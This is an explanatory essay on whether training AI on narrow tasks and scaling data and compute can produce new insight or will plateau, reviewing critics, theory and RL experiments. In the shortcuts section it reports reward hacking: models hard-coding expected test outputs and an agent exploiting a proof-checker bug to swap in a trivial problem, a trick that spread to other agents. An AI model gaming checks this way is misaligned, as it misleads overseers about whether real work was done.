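# Can training on today's machine-learning tasks produce new insight, or will AI progress plateau?

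## What the plateau argument claims

Most artificial intelligence (AI) today is built with deep learning, in which engineers train large neural networks on data instead of writing rules by hand. Since 2012, deep learning has transformed speech recognition, image recognition, translation and game playing, and it is the basis of the language models that now write text and software. Some researchers expect that more data and more compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model) will take deep learning to human-level ability and beyond. Others expect a plateau, meaning a lasting slowdown in the improvement of AI capabilities.

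One argument for a plateau rests on two claims. The first is that researchers spend their effort raising scores on narrow tasks, which will never yield the fundamental insights that dangerous capabilities require. The second is that the gains from scaling up data and compute are running out. If both are true, there is some reason to think that AI will stall before it becomes dangerous.

### How developers make and test a model

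A language model is a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion of them. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts the next piece of text in a very large corpus, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the text that actually came next. Developers track the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true next piece, so lower is better. Using natural logarithms, a probability of one in ten gives a loss of about 2.3 on that piece, and a probability of one in two gives about 0.7. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant.

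Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is easiest with verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer can check with little computation, such as writing a program that comes with tests. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then connect the model to tools such as a search engine or an environment for running code. Software passes the model's requests to the tool and returns the results, so the model can work through a long job in many steps. The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

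Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The system produces outputs for test inputs whose desired answers the researchers already know. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, credited benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because everyone faces the same test and can repeat it cheaply. But he also noted that winning models on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, are often so specialised that nobody can use them on the real-world version of the same problem.

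### The premises

The plateau argument generalises that complaint. In full it runs:

1. Current AI research optimises scores on narrow tasks.
2. Optimising such scores yields no fundamental insight.
3. Scaling up what already exists gives diminishing returns.
4. Dangerous capabilities need fundamental insight.
5. Progress will therefore stall before AI becomes dangerous.

Any of the four premises could be false while the others hold.

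It was easier to defend calling current research narrow when the leading examples were chess and Go. Predicting text is a single task with a single score, but the text includes arithmetic, law and chemistry, so a network trained on all of it may not have learned something narrow. Tests on problems unlike the training material provide evidence about this. A few researchers working on a new paradigm (a way of building AI that departs from pretraining followed by RL) would also be enough to make the premise false.

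Even if everyone did nothing except chase scores, they might still produce insight, because the only way to score well on a hard enough task may be to find something new. Theory can help show what a training objective can teach, as can controlled experiments in which researchers know exactly what a model has seen. The most direct evidence is the record of discoveries.

A weak form of the diminishing-returns claim is true, and almost nobody disputes it. If each tenfold increase in compute produces an equal step of improvement, each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Progress still stays steady as long as compute grows tenfold at regular intervals. It stalls only if the inputs cannot keep multiplying, so supporting the premise requires projections of chips, electricity, data and money as well as measurements of returns.

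The assumption that danger requires insight is perhaps the argument's least examined premise. An attacker doesn't need a new idea to break into computer systems faster and more cheaply than before using known techniques. Only tests of specific hazardous abilities and records of actual misuse can show how much harm is possible without new ideas.

The reasoning also has a gap. If danger requires insight and training for higher scores cannot produce it, AI could improve for decades without stalling and still be harmless. Diminishing returns may set in at any level of ability, including one that is already dangerous. The argument's only reason to expect a plateau before AI becomes dangerous, rather than after, is therefore its claim that danger requires insight.

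### Two meanings of insight

People who make the argument use "insight" in two senses. Researchers may gain insight into how to build intelligence, and the systems they build may produce insight of their own. A system's insight could be a new result, which answers an open question, or a new concept, which changes how people pose later questions.

Defenders of the argument tend to illustrate the claim that chasing scores produces no insight with what researchers failed to learn. The claim that danger requires insight is more plausible when it refers to the systems' own insight, because a machine incapable of a new idea cannot invent a new weapon. The two claims do not connect, since engineers might train a system that has ideas without understanding how it has them, much as evolution produced human inventors without understanding anything.

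Chollet wrote that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess program, but neither that knowledge nor the program carried over to anything except similar board games. The claim about researchers' knowledge is separate from the claim about the program. Testing the first requires studies of how AI research advances, while testing the second requires evidence of how trained systems behave and what they discover. The two are connected only where AI systems do AI research, because a system's insight could then be an insight into how to build the next system.

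### What would count as a plateau

Benchmark scores can level off for several reasons. One is saturation, which happens when scores are so close to the maximum that there is little room for further improvement to show. By 2021 machines had passed the measured human scores on well-known reading tests such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) objected that these tests measure only a very limited version of the skills they are named after, and that models can often pass them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Whatever a saturated test measures, its flat scores are not evidence about whether AI is still advancing.

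A field can also keep progressing after one of its methods stops improving. In the 1970s, some speech-recognition systems relied on expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Richard Sutton (2019) recounts in *The Bitter Lesson* that statistical methods that did far more computation beat them. Deep learning later improved on the statistical methods. Someone who followed only the systems built on expert knowledge would have wrongly concluded that speech recognition had plateaued.

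A general slowdown is harder to establish because it would have to appear across many benchmarks, including new and unsaturated ones, and persist when developers change methods. A capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, is one tool for detecting it.

### Dreyfus, Marcus and Chollet

Versions of the argument are almost as old as the field. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) argued that digital programs leave out three human ways of handling information. The first is fringe consciousness, the background awareness that draws a chess player's eye to a promising part of the board before any calculation starts. The other two are telling the essential from the accidental and tolerating ambiguity. Dreyfus thought programmers could make progress on some intelligent activities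 that do not depend on these abilities, but that progress on the rest would require computers "of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype.

Dreyfus later described a recurring pattern in AI research, in which striking early success on an easy version of a problem is followed by diminishing returns. He considered two explanations. Each step might take more effort than the last, just as acceleration takes more energy near the speed of light, or the field might have reached a discontinuity, where extra effort is useless and only a different technique will work. In the second case, the field would be like a man climbing a tree to reach the moon. Mitchell quotes a version with a monkey from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer. Dreyfus called the underlying error the "first-step fallacy", a term from the machine-translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.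 It is the belief that any improvement, however trivial, is progress along a continuum that ends in true AI.

Dreyfus's comparison of AI progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon assumes what it needs to prove. We know roughly how tall trees grow and how far away the moon is, but nobody knew how far a chess program was from general intelligence. Dreyfus also saw no way for a chess program to handle the rapidly growing number of possible moves without something like a human player's grasp of the whole position, yet Deep Blue beat the world champion by massive search.

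*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, a 1994 paper on a prize for conversational programs, describes an imaginary contest in human-powered flight. The first winner has big springs on his shoes, and twenty-five years later everyone is still manufacturing springs. A badly chosen test can keep researchers working on the easiest trick that wins it. But the paper is not pessimistic about research as a whole, and allows that many small results may one day lead to a dramatic demonstration.

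The psychologist Gary Marcus applied the argument to deep learning in *Deep Learning* (2018), writing that the method "may well be approaching a wall". He repeated the prediction in 2022. The paper opens with Chollet's remark from December 2017 that vision and speech had already reached diminishing returns. Marcus's main objection was that neural networks generalise by interpolation, so they handle cases that lie between their training examples but fail on cases outside them.

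Marcus's simplest evidence came from experiments in 1997, in which he trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied the even numbers they had seen and some even numbers they had not, but failed on every odd number; for example, they gave 14 for 15. Adding hidden units or layers did not help. Larger networks showed comparable weaknesses. A successor to the DeepMind system that had mastered Atari video games failed at the game Breakout when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. The mean accuracy of sixteen question-answering models fell from 75% to 36% when researchers added a distracting sentence to the passages they were asked about.

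These results show that high scores can hide shallow solutions. Marcus extrapolated from them that no larger network could do better, but later models have contradicted parts of that claim. He doubted that deep learning had much to offer on commonsense questions, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, which language models now answer easily. His worry about research culture does not depend on such examples. He feared that contests that package every problem neatly could trap the field in a "local minimum", where every small change makes things worse even though something much better lies further off. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many.

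Chollet made the objection more precise by separating skill from the ability to acquire it. He argued that experimenters can "buy" skill, either by building in prior knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. His hypothetical example was a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one in storage and returns the action recorded there. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at anything else. His real example was OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably.

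Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience and allowing for how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. He built a set of puzzles, the first ARC-AGI test, to measure this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out a likely weakness, which is that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet left open that methods derived from deep learning might come to generalise more strongly, but he argued that beating champions with unlimited training data could never show that they had.

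### The case for scale

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from Deep Blue. The chess researchers who lost to it had tried to build in human understanding of the game, and they protested that people don't play by brute force. Sutton thought their approach was the mistake. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, building in human knowledge had helped at first and then plateaued, while general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation, chiefly search and learning, had proved far more effective. If he was right, it matters little that Deep Blue taught nobody about cognition, because researchers can make progress without insight into minds as long as their methods keep improving with scale.

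The scaling hypothesis applies this thought to neural networks. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern (2020) describes intelligence as simple units and simple learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a sufficient scale. His evidence was GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than its predecessor and trained only to predict text. It could do arithmetic, translate and solve anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to pick up tasks this way.

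Gwern also offered a mechanism that responds directly to Chollet's lookup-table argument. A network needs less room to store tens of thousands of sums than to represent the rules of addition, so at first it memorises. But the internet contains far too many sums to store, and at some point the most compact way to predict them all is to add. Chollet expected that more data would leave a system's generalisation as local as before, while Gwern expected that enough varied data would force the system into general solutions. Experiments can address this disagreement.

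Falling loss alone will not settle whether AI progress will plateau. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, lists the premises of the enthusiasts' case. The first is that loss will keep falling with more compute and data, without new conceptual advances. The post predicts that larger models will get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that little will come of this.

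Sutton himself has come to doubt language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they mimic what people say, have no goals and do not learn from the consequences of what they do. He added that gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but nothing in it favours solutions that generalise well. Patel objected that a model might start by imitating people and then learn through RL, as models had in mathematics, where they had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

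Speaking in 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they made enormous use of computation but were then limited by the finite supply of human text. Javed added that current systems entirely lack the ability to form new abstractions and plan with them, which amounts to saying that they lack insight in the sense of new concepts. Both men have a stake in the matter because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They don't expect AI in general to stall. Sutton predicts that one method will reach its limits, and he thinks a machine that keeps learning from its own experience is within reach.

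## Theoretical arguments about what training on a task can teach

Some arguments that training cannot produce insight are based on the fact that gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to lower its error, whether or not the adjustments have anything to do with understanding. Others are based on the fact that language models learn from text people have already written. Arguments that training can produce insight are based on what a network needs to reach very low error, and on what changes when training no longer depends on human examples.

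### Shortcuts

The simplest objection has three premises:

1. Training favours whatever lowers error on the training data.
2. On most tasks, features that merely accompany the right answer are enough to score well on that data.
3. Those features are often easier to learn than the ones that make the answer right.

A model can therefore score highly without any understanding. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that relies on background texture instead of the object's shape. If the cows in a set of photographs nearly always stand on grass, a network can label them by the grass, but it will then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

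But a shortcut lasts only as long as training doesn't penalise it. In programming, as Zhao points out, a compiler rejects a program with mismatched types however natural it looks, so the features that accompany valid code are nearly the same as those that make it valid. Such checks still have gaps. A model rewarded for passing tests can write the expected outputs into its program. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group.

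The argument works as a warning against reading too much into one score, but it doesn't show that training cannot produce understanding. Its third premise is false for some tasks, and Gwern's example of addition suggests that varied training can make it false for more.

### Prediction and explanation

A model might predict perfectly without using shortcuts and still not explain anything. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that scientific insight consists of finding reusable mechanisms, whereas machine learning trains models to predict accurately, which doesn't require finding those mechanisms. They conclude that today's models are "fundamentally ill-suited" to scientific discovery, although they can speed it up.

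They use a standard example from the philosophy of science. Given the angle of the sun, anyone can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. Both calculations predict equally well, but only the first explains its result. The difference matters when someone intervenes, because sawing the pole in half shortens the shadow, but covering the shadow doesn't change the pole. They also cite an experiment in which models predicted planetary orbits accurately without having learned Newtonian mechanics.

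Most of a reply can be drawn from Posner and colleagues' own description of good explanation as the smallest collection of mechanisms that accounts for the largest collection of observations. If that is right, a model that has to predict many different things with limited capacity is under pressure to find explanations. For example, a model trained on orbits, pendulums and tides gains something from a law that covers all three, while a model trained only on orbits gains nothing from the law's wider scope. A model that can also carry out experiments gets data in which causes can be distinguished from mere correlations.

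Posner and colleagues doubt that this pressure is enough, and want designers to organise models around mechanisms from the start. The evidence they review is mixed. Researchers found features in protein language models that match known binding sites, but the circuits they found in single-cell models reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. Prediction is therefore distinct from explanation, and accurate prediction on narrow data does not guarantee insight. But it does not follow that training for prediction cannot yield explanations.

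### The abstraction barrier

Khurram Javed's complaint that current systems cannot form new abstractions has a more developed counterpart in the report by Genewein and colleagues, who wrote it at Google DeepMind. It concerns the path from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level AI, to superintelligence, and lists an "abstraction barrier" among seven possible bottlenecks. The reasoning is that:

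1. Current models learn mainly from text, in which people have already turned the world into concepts.
2. Such training teaches a model to absorb and recombine those concepts.
3. Forming a new concept means abstracting it from raw observation, which recombination does not do.
4. So these models may stay within existing human concepts, and be superhuman only in speed and memory.

They ask what a modern model could do if its training text were just as long but contained only the science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) makes the more general point that concepts must already exist before they can be combined.

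The thought experiment is weaker than it looks, because no person who had read only pre-Newtonian science could have reached general relativity either. That took a whole society, with instruments and generations of experiments, so a fair comparison would give the machine similar opportunities.

The third premise is also doubtful in mathematics. Mathematicians can define a complex number as a pair of real numbers with a particular rule for multiplying pairs. Formally, the definition only recombines things they already had. The hard part was seeing that this combination, out of countless others, was useful. A system that can search through combinations and tell which are useful could form mathematical concepts without raw sensory data.

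The case for the barrier draws on a philosophical argument by Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, that computation cannot discover basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. But *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends Lerchner's reasoning, notes that its main target is the idea that machines could be conscious. Whether a computer can form a concept that improves its predictions or shortens its proofs is a separate question, and researchers can answer it by observing the computer's behaviour, even if nobody can determine whether the computer has experiences.

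There is little direct evidence. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not come up with the concept of zero after pretraining on language, but learned it quickly from a few examples. The paper leaves the general question open, but suggests that scale alone won't be enough. Genewein and colleagues also leave it open. They suggest that models may have to learn by interacting with the world, in which case the pace of physical experiments could limit progress. They also suggest that large groups of AI systems might outperform people even if no single system could get past the barrier. The barrier is a reasonable hypothesis about models trained only on text, but nobody has shown that it exists, and it would not apply to every way of training.

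### Imitation and continual learning

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, considers a system that keeps learning for years. Human experts do this, and he thinks that if a group of them were sealed off for a century they would emerge with entirely new fields of science. His argument is about whether a model could pick up this ability by imitating a learner:

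1. A continual learner permanently changes its own weights, over millions of steps that build on one another.
2. A model trained by imitation has fixed weights when people use it. To imitate a continual learner, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing text.
3. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, cannot do this in practice.
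4. So imitation cannot turn a transformer into a continual learner.

Byrnes imagines a transformer trained to imitate another program as that program learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million rounds. He expects the transformer to copy the moves of a beginner or an expert, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves until it plays better than any example it was trained on. He argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will eventually learn is to run it, and that running it is no longer imitation.

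He makes the same point about language models by imagining that developers remove all linear algebra from the training data, then give the trained model linear algebra textbooks to read. Each sentence in the textbooks would relate one unfamiliar concept to another. He predicts that the model could not build on the textbooks, because it would have to work out the whole subject again in each pass through its layers. He says nobody has run the experiment.

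One commenter answered that a model can write notes for itself. If it works out a helpful way to think about matrices and writes it down, later passes can start from there, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. Byrnes replied that the notes are just more textbook material, read by a model whose weights have not changed. Another commenter attributed the problem to transformers rather than to imitation. In one pass, a transformer can carry out only about as many steps of gradient descent as it has layers, but a network that carries a large memory forward from step to step would not have this limit.

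A more damaging reply to the plateau argument is that developers don't have to rely on imitation. They can collect a model's successful work, train the model on it and repeat. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that methods for updating weights in this way may be closer than commonly assumed. Byrnes grants that such a system might exist, but says its ability to learn would come from the code that updates the weights. He doubts that language models could get new concepts into their own weights this way, but doesn't argue this in detail. He also warns readers not to infer that language models cannot scale to superintelligence. His narrow conclusion is plausible, though it depends on an unproved third premise, and it gives reason to expect a plateau only if developers stick to imitation.

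### Forming concepts and solving posed problems

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objects to treating success on more and more tasks as progress towards general intelligence. He calls a person's idea "originary" if they came up with it themselves, even if others had it first. He says children form the concept of a chair largely by themselves and then attach the word to it, whereas language models take both from text.

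He believes general intelligence requires this ability, and that the thinking behind it is almost absent from the training data. Mathematicians publish results and leave out the failed ideas, false starts and half-conscious rules of thumb that led to them. A few, such as Pólya and Hadamard, wrote about how they thought, but he considers them exceptions. If he is right, a model trained on text learns what discoveries look like but not how people make them. A model could solve posed problems without having learned this, since somebody else has already chosen the concepts and set the goal.

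Demski answered that current models are slightly creative, and pointed to an experiment in which a model trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write out the function. Benson-Tilsen thought this showed only that the model could name elements it already had. In a separate reply, Demski described the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. A system that reached it would answer questions better than any human expert and would, he thought, already be quite dangerous. If so, the lack of originary ideas would offer little protection.

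It's also unclear that solving posed problems is so separate from forming new concepts. Mathematicians often introduce a definition because they cannot finish a proof without it, and a hard enough problem may force a machine to do the same. AI systems have now settled long-open problems, so anyone can check whether their proofs introduce concepts that other people go on to use. A commenter on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* proposed a similar test, in which a language model solves a problem by introducing a new definition that people find compelling and useful. Benson-Tilsen replied that he would need more context. That is fair, since a lucky search might turn up one good definition, but his claim is hard to confirm or refute without an agreed test. He is right that solving a problem and forming a concept are different achievements, but that doesn't show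 that training on problems can never teach a machine to form concepts.

### Predicting as compressing

The main theoretical argument that training can produce new insight starts from the fact that prediction and data compression are exactly equivalent. Suppose a weather station reports one of four conditions each day, and a forecaster assigns them the probabilities below. The station can save space by giving shorter codes to more likely conditions.

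| Weather | Predicted probability | Code | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Fog | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

No code is the beginning of another, so 010110 can only mean sun, rain, snow. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, the average report takes 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four conditions had codes of equal length. If all four conditions are in fact equally common, the forecaster's codes average 2.25 bits, so they save space only when the predictions are accurate.

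Each code's length is the negative base-2 logarithm of the predicted probability, so the average length is the forecaster's log-perplexity in bits. With the natural logarithms used earlier, 1.75 bits is about 1.21. When the probabilities are not powers of one half, arithmetic coding can encode a whole text at once and come within about two bits of the ideal total. The equivalence also holds in the other direction, because a code's length implies a probability, such as one in eight for a three-bit code. Lowering a language model's pretraining loss is therefore the same as shortening the file into which the model could compress its training text.

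Now suppose the four conditions always follow one another in a fixed order. A forecaster who has noticed this needs about two bits for the first day and almost none after that. The saving comes from knowing how the weather behaves. The argument is that the same applies to everything in a corpus. People produce text by reasoning about the world, so the best way to compress it is to model the reasoning and the world, and a network trained to predict text well enough will have to learn such models.

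Genewein and colleagues connect the idea to a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff began in the 1960s. An ideal predictor considers every computable process that could have produced the data, gives exponentially more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates the weights as data arrive. On average over all computable processes, it makes the fewest errors. No computer can run this predictor, but Genewein and colleagues argue that pretraining a large network approximates it with limited resources, and does so more closely with scale. They describe their arguments as "neither complete nor conclusive".

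This also weakens the abstraction barrier. A corpus of planetary observations from before Newton would compress much better with the law of gravitation than without it. Training for prediction can therefore favour a concept that no human has had.

Gradient descent might not find the concept, as the models that predicted orbits without Newtonian mechanics suggest. A short description can exist but be impossible to find in practice. Encrypted text is the extreme case. A short program and a key produce it, but it should look random to anyone without the key. Learning a deep idea may also barely change the average loss. If the idea saves one bit per piece of text in passages that make up a millionth of the corpus, learning it lowers the average loss by only a millionth of a bit. Prediction and compression are provably equivalent, but real training only tends to discover the processes behind its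 data. This tendency is stronger when those processes affect a lot of text and are not too hard to find.

### Self-play and verifiable tasks

Reinforcement learning removes the dependence on human examples more directly, most clearly in the board game Go. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on human games, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2017, its successor AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, learned only by playing against itself, and beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none.

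AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses both to decide which sequences of moves to explore. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network would by itself. The system plays a game against itself using this search, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the actual result. The improved network makes the next round of search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from. AlphaZero did the same for chess and the Japanese game shogi.

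The loop needs no human games. New information comes from the rules, which decide who has won, and search uses computation to turn that information into skill. This is why training on a system's own output can succeed. Genewein and colleagues note that naive repeated training on self-generated data can lead to a plateau or even degeneration, but here search improves on the network's first guess before the network learns from it.

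Language models can use a similar loop when a computer can check their answers. In the debate with Benson-Tilsen, Demski described three ceilings on what a model can learn. With pretraining alone, the ceiling is roughly what people can produce many examples of. Training on human ratings raises it to what people can recognise as better, since a reader may recognise a good proof without being able to write one. Training on verifiable tasks raises it again, because the model can try many lines of reasoning and learn from those that reach a correct answer, including ones no person has thought of.

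The loop does need some successes to learn from. Ten thousand attempts will yield about ten successes if the model solves the problem once in a thousand tries, but almost certainly none if it solves it once in a trillion. Go avoids this difficulty because one side wins even when both play at random, but random text almost never forms a proof of anything interesting. This is one reason the successful reasoning systems all begin, as Zhao observes, with a pretrained model. They need human examples to get started, but those examples don't limit how much they can improve.

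The argument therefore holds for tasks where success can be checked reliably and the model can reach a first success. That is enough to refute any general claim that training on a task cannot produce better results than the human examples of it. The argument is harder to extend to choosing a research question or judging whether a definition is worth having, because nobody has a program that can determine which choice is best.

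### Which tasks have learnable structure

Zhao tries to make this dependence on feedback precise by distinguishing three properties of a problem with yes-or-no answers. Such a problem is expressible in a class of functions if some function in the class gives the right answer for every input. It is computable if some program always halts with the right answer. The third property, learnability, has a standard definition called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). For any target in the class and any distribution of examples, an algorithm must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with an error rate of at most ε. The number of examples it needs may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

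A function can be easy to compute but hard to learn from examples. A computer with the key can encrypt a message quickly using the standard method AES, but if AES is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn to do so from examples without the key. A class that contains more functions can also be harder to learn. The VC dimension measures how rich a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If the dimension is d, learning a function to within error ε with probability at least 1 − δ requires at most on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples. A class with infinite dimension is unlearnable in this sense.

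The class of all computable functions has infinite VC dimension. For any finite set of inputs and any yes/no labeling of them, a lookup table that stores those labels and answers "no" to every other input is a computable function that fits the labeling. So however many examples a learner has seen, some computable function fits them all and gives the wrong answer to the next one.

The definition requires success on every possible distribution of examples, so this does not prove that general learning is impossible. Real programs and sentences are a tiny, highly structured part of what is possible. Zhao points out that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet automated tools decided the question for all 2,057 programs in a 2025 competition benchmark. The theorems show that learning needs favourable structure, but not how much of it the world contains.

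Zhao therefore adds a five-level classification by the quality of the feedback a learner receives:

| Level | Feedback | Example | Expected result of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None that separates right from wrong | The halting problem in general | No progress |
| 1 | The target shifts as the learner adapts | Gaming a ranking algorithm | Unstable |
| 2 | Noisy but informative | Image classification | Depends on data |
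| 3 | Errors eventually show, but nothing confirms success | Testing a program | Improves without confirmation |
| 4 | An immediate, definite check on every output | Checking a formal proof | Predictable progress |

The classification is unproven but testable. Zhao accepts that it would be undermined if tasks at lower levels regularly scaled more predictably than tasks at higher ones. Zhao's treatment of mathematics is inconsistent. One passage predicts reliable progress in theorem proving because a program can check every proof, but a later one states that systems built on statistical prediction "cannot prove mathematical theorems" because proofs demand certainty. The first passage was right. A model can guess at proofs as long as a strict checker rejects the invalid ones, and Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language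 in which a computer can check each step.

### A ceiling on reliability

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a limit that no increase in scale can overcome. Let X be the prompt and Y the desired output. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the prompt, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The reliability ceiling is the ratio

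R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

Suppose a customer wants a poster in one of four equally likely colours, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the customer's prompt asks for a warm colour, and two of the four are warm, the prompt removes 1 bit. No model can then pick the right colour more than half the time on average, because the prompt does not contain the other bit.

The proof assumes that all the model's information about this output comes from the prompt. Processing the prompt can lose information about the desired output, Y, but cannot add any, so the model's answer can share no more information with Y than the prompt does. Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part that more context, such as a customer's answers to questions, would remove and a part that nothing would remove because the right answer is a matter of taste. Retrieving documents or using tools can therefore raise the ceiling. Formal proofs,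 arithmetic and fully specified programs have a ceiling of 1, provided that any correct answer counts as a match.

Those exceptions include much of what matters for new results. The theorem also accounts for information but not for the computation needed to use it. A large number fully determines its prime factors, so factoring has a ceiling of 1 however long the calculation takes. The theorem also assumes that the task and its desired output are given, so it doesn't cover choosing new problems or inventing concepts.

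Majumdar also derives a scaling law in which loss depends on whichever is scarcer, training data or model size, plus an irreducible amount that reflects information missing from the prompt. The derivation assumes that the strengths of the statistical patterns shared across tasks fall off as a power law. Where that holds, the result gives a reason to expect diminishing returns as loss falls smoothly towards a floor. But the floor depends on the mixture of tasks and prompts, so it changes when developers train on different tasks or let the model gather more information.

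## Controlled experiments on whether training creates new abilities

When a released model does something impressive, outsiders usually can't tell whether it copied the method from its training data. To find out, researchers train models themselves or compare two versions of a model that differ in only one stage of training. They then test for an ability that the earlier stage did not supply. Many recent experiments of this kind concern reinforcement learning (RL) on verifiable tasks. RL has raised the scores of many released models, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model anything new or only makes it more consistent at what the base model could already do.

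### Pass@k

Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). If RL raises the success rate to 50%, pass@1 becomes fifty times higher, but the base model could already solve the problem. A higher pass@1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean a new ability. Better evidence would be a problem whose pass@k is close to zero before training, even for large k, and high afterwards.

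Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k attempts drawn from the n that contain at least one success. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

No number of failures proves that a model cannot solve a problem, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. If it fails 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. In these experiments, a "new" ability is one where the model succeeded too rarely to detect before training and succeeds often enough to be useful afterward.

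### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against RL creating new abilities. It compared base models, from the Qwen2.5 family with 7 to 32 billion weights and an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, with versions trained by RL on mathematics problems. The trained versions did better on mathematics benchmarks when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern. In one of the paper's own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while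 the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

A base model could guess some of these answers, since they are often short numbers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and had reasoned validly at least once on 24 of them. The same was true of 5 of 6 hard problems from the AIME competition, so guessing doesn't explain much of the result.

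They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that RL had selected among solutions the base model already produced. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every k. If RL could only select and distillation could only copy, the plateau argument would be strong, because the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from.

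However, the fall in pass@256 is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that in standard RL the model makes only about eight attempts at each training problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 so close to 1 that further training on the problem cannot raise it. But further training still narrows the range of answers the model gives, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. So pass@256 will tend to fall whether or not the model is also learning something new.

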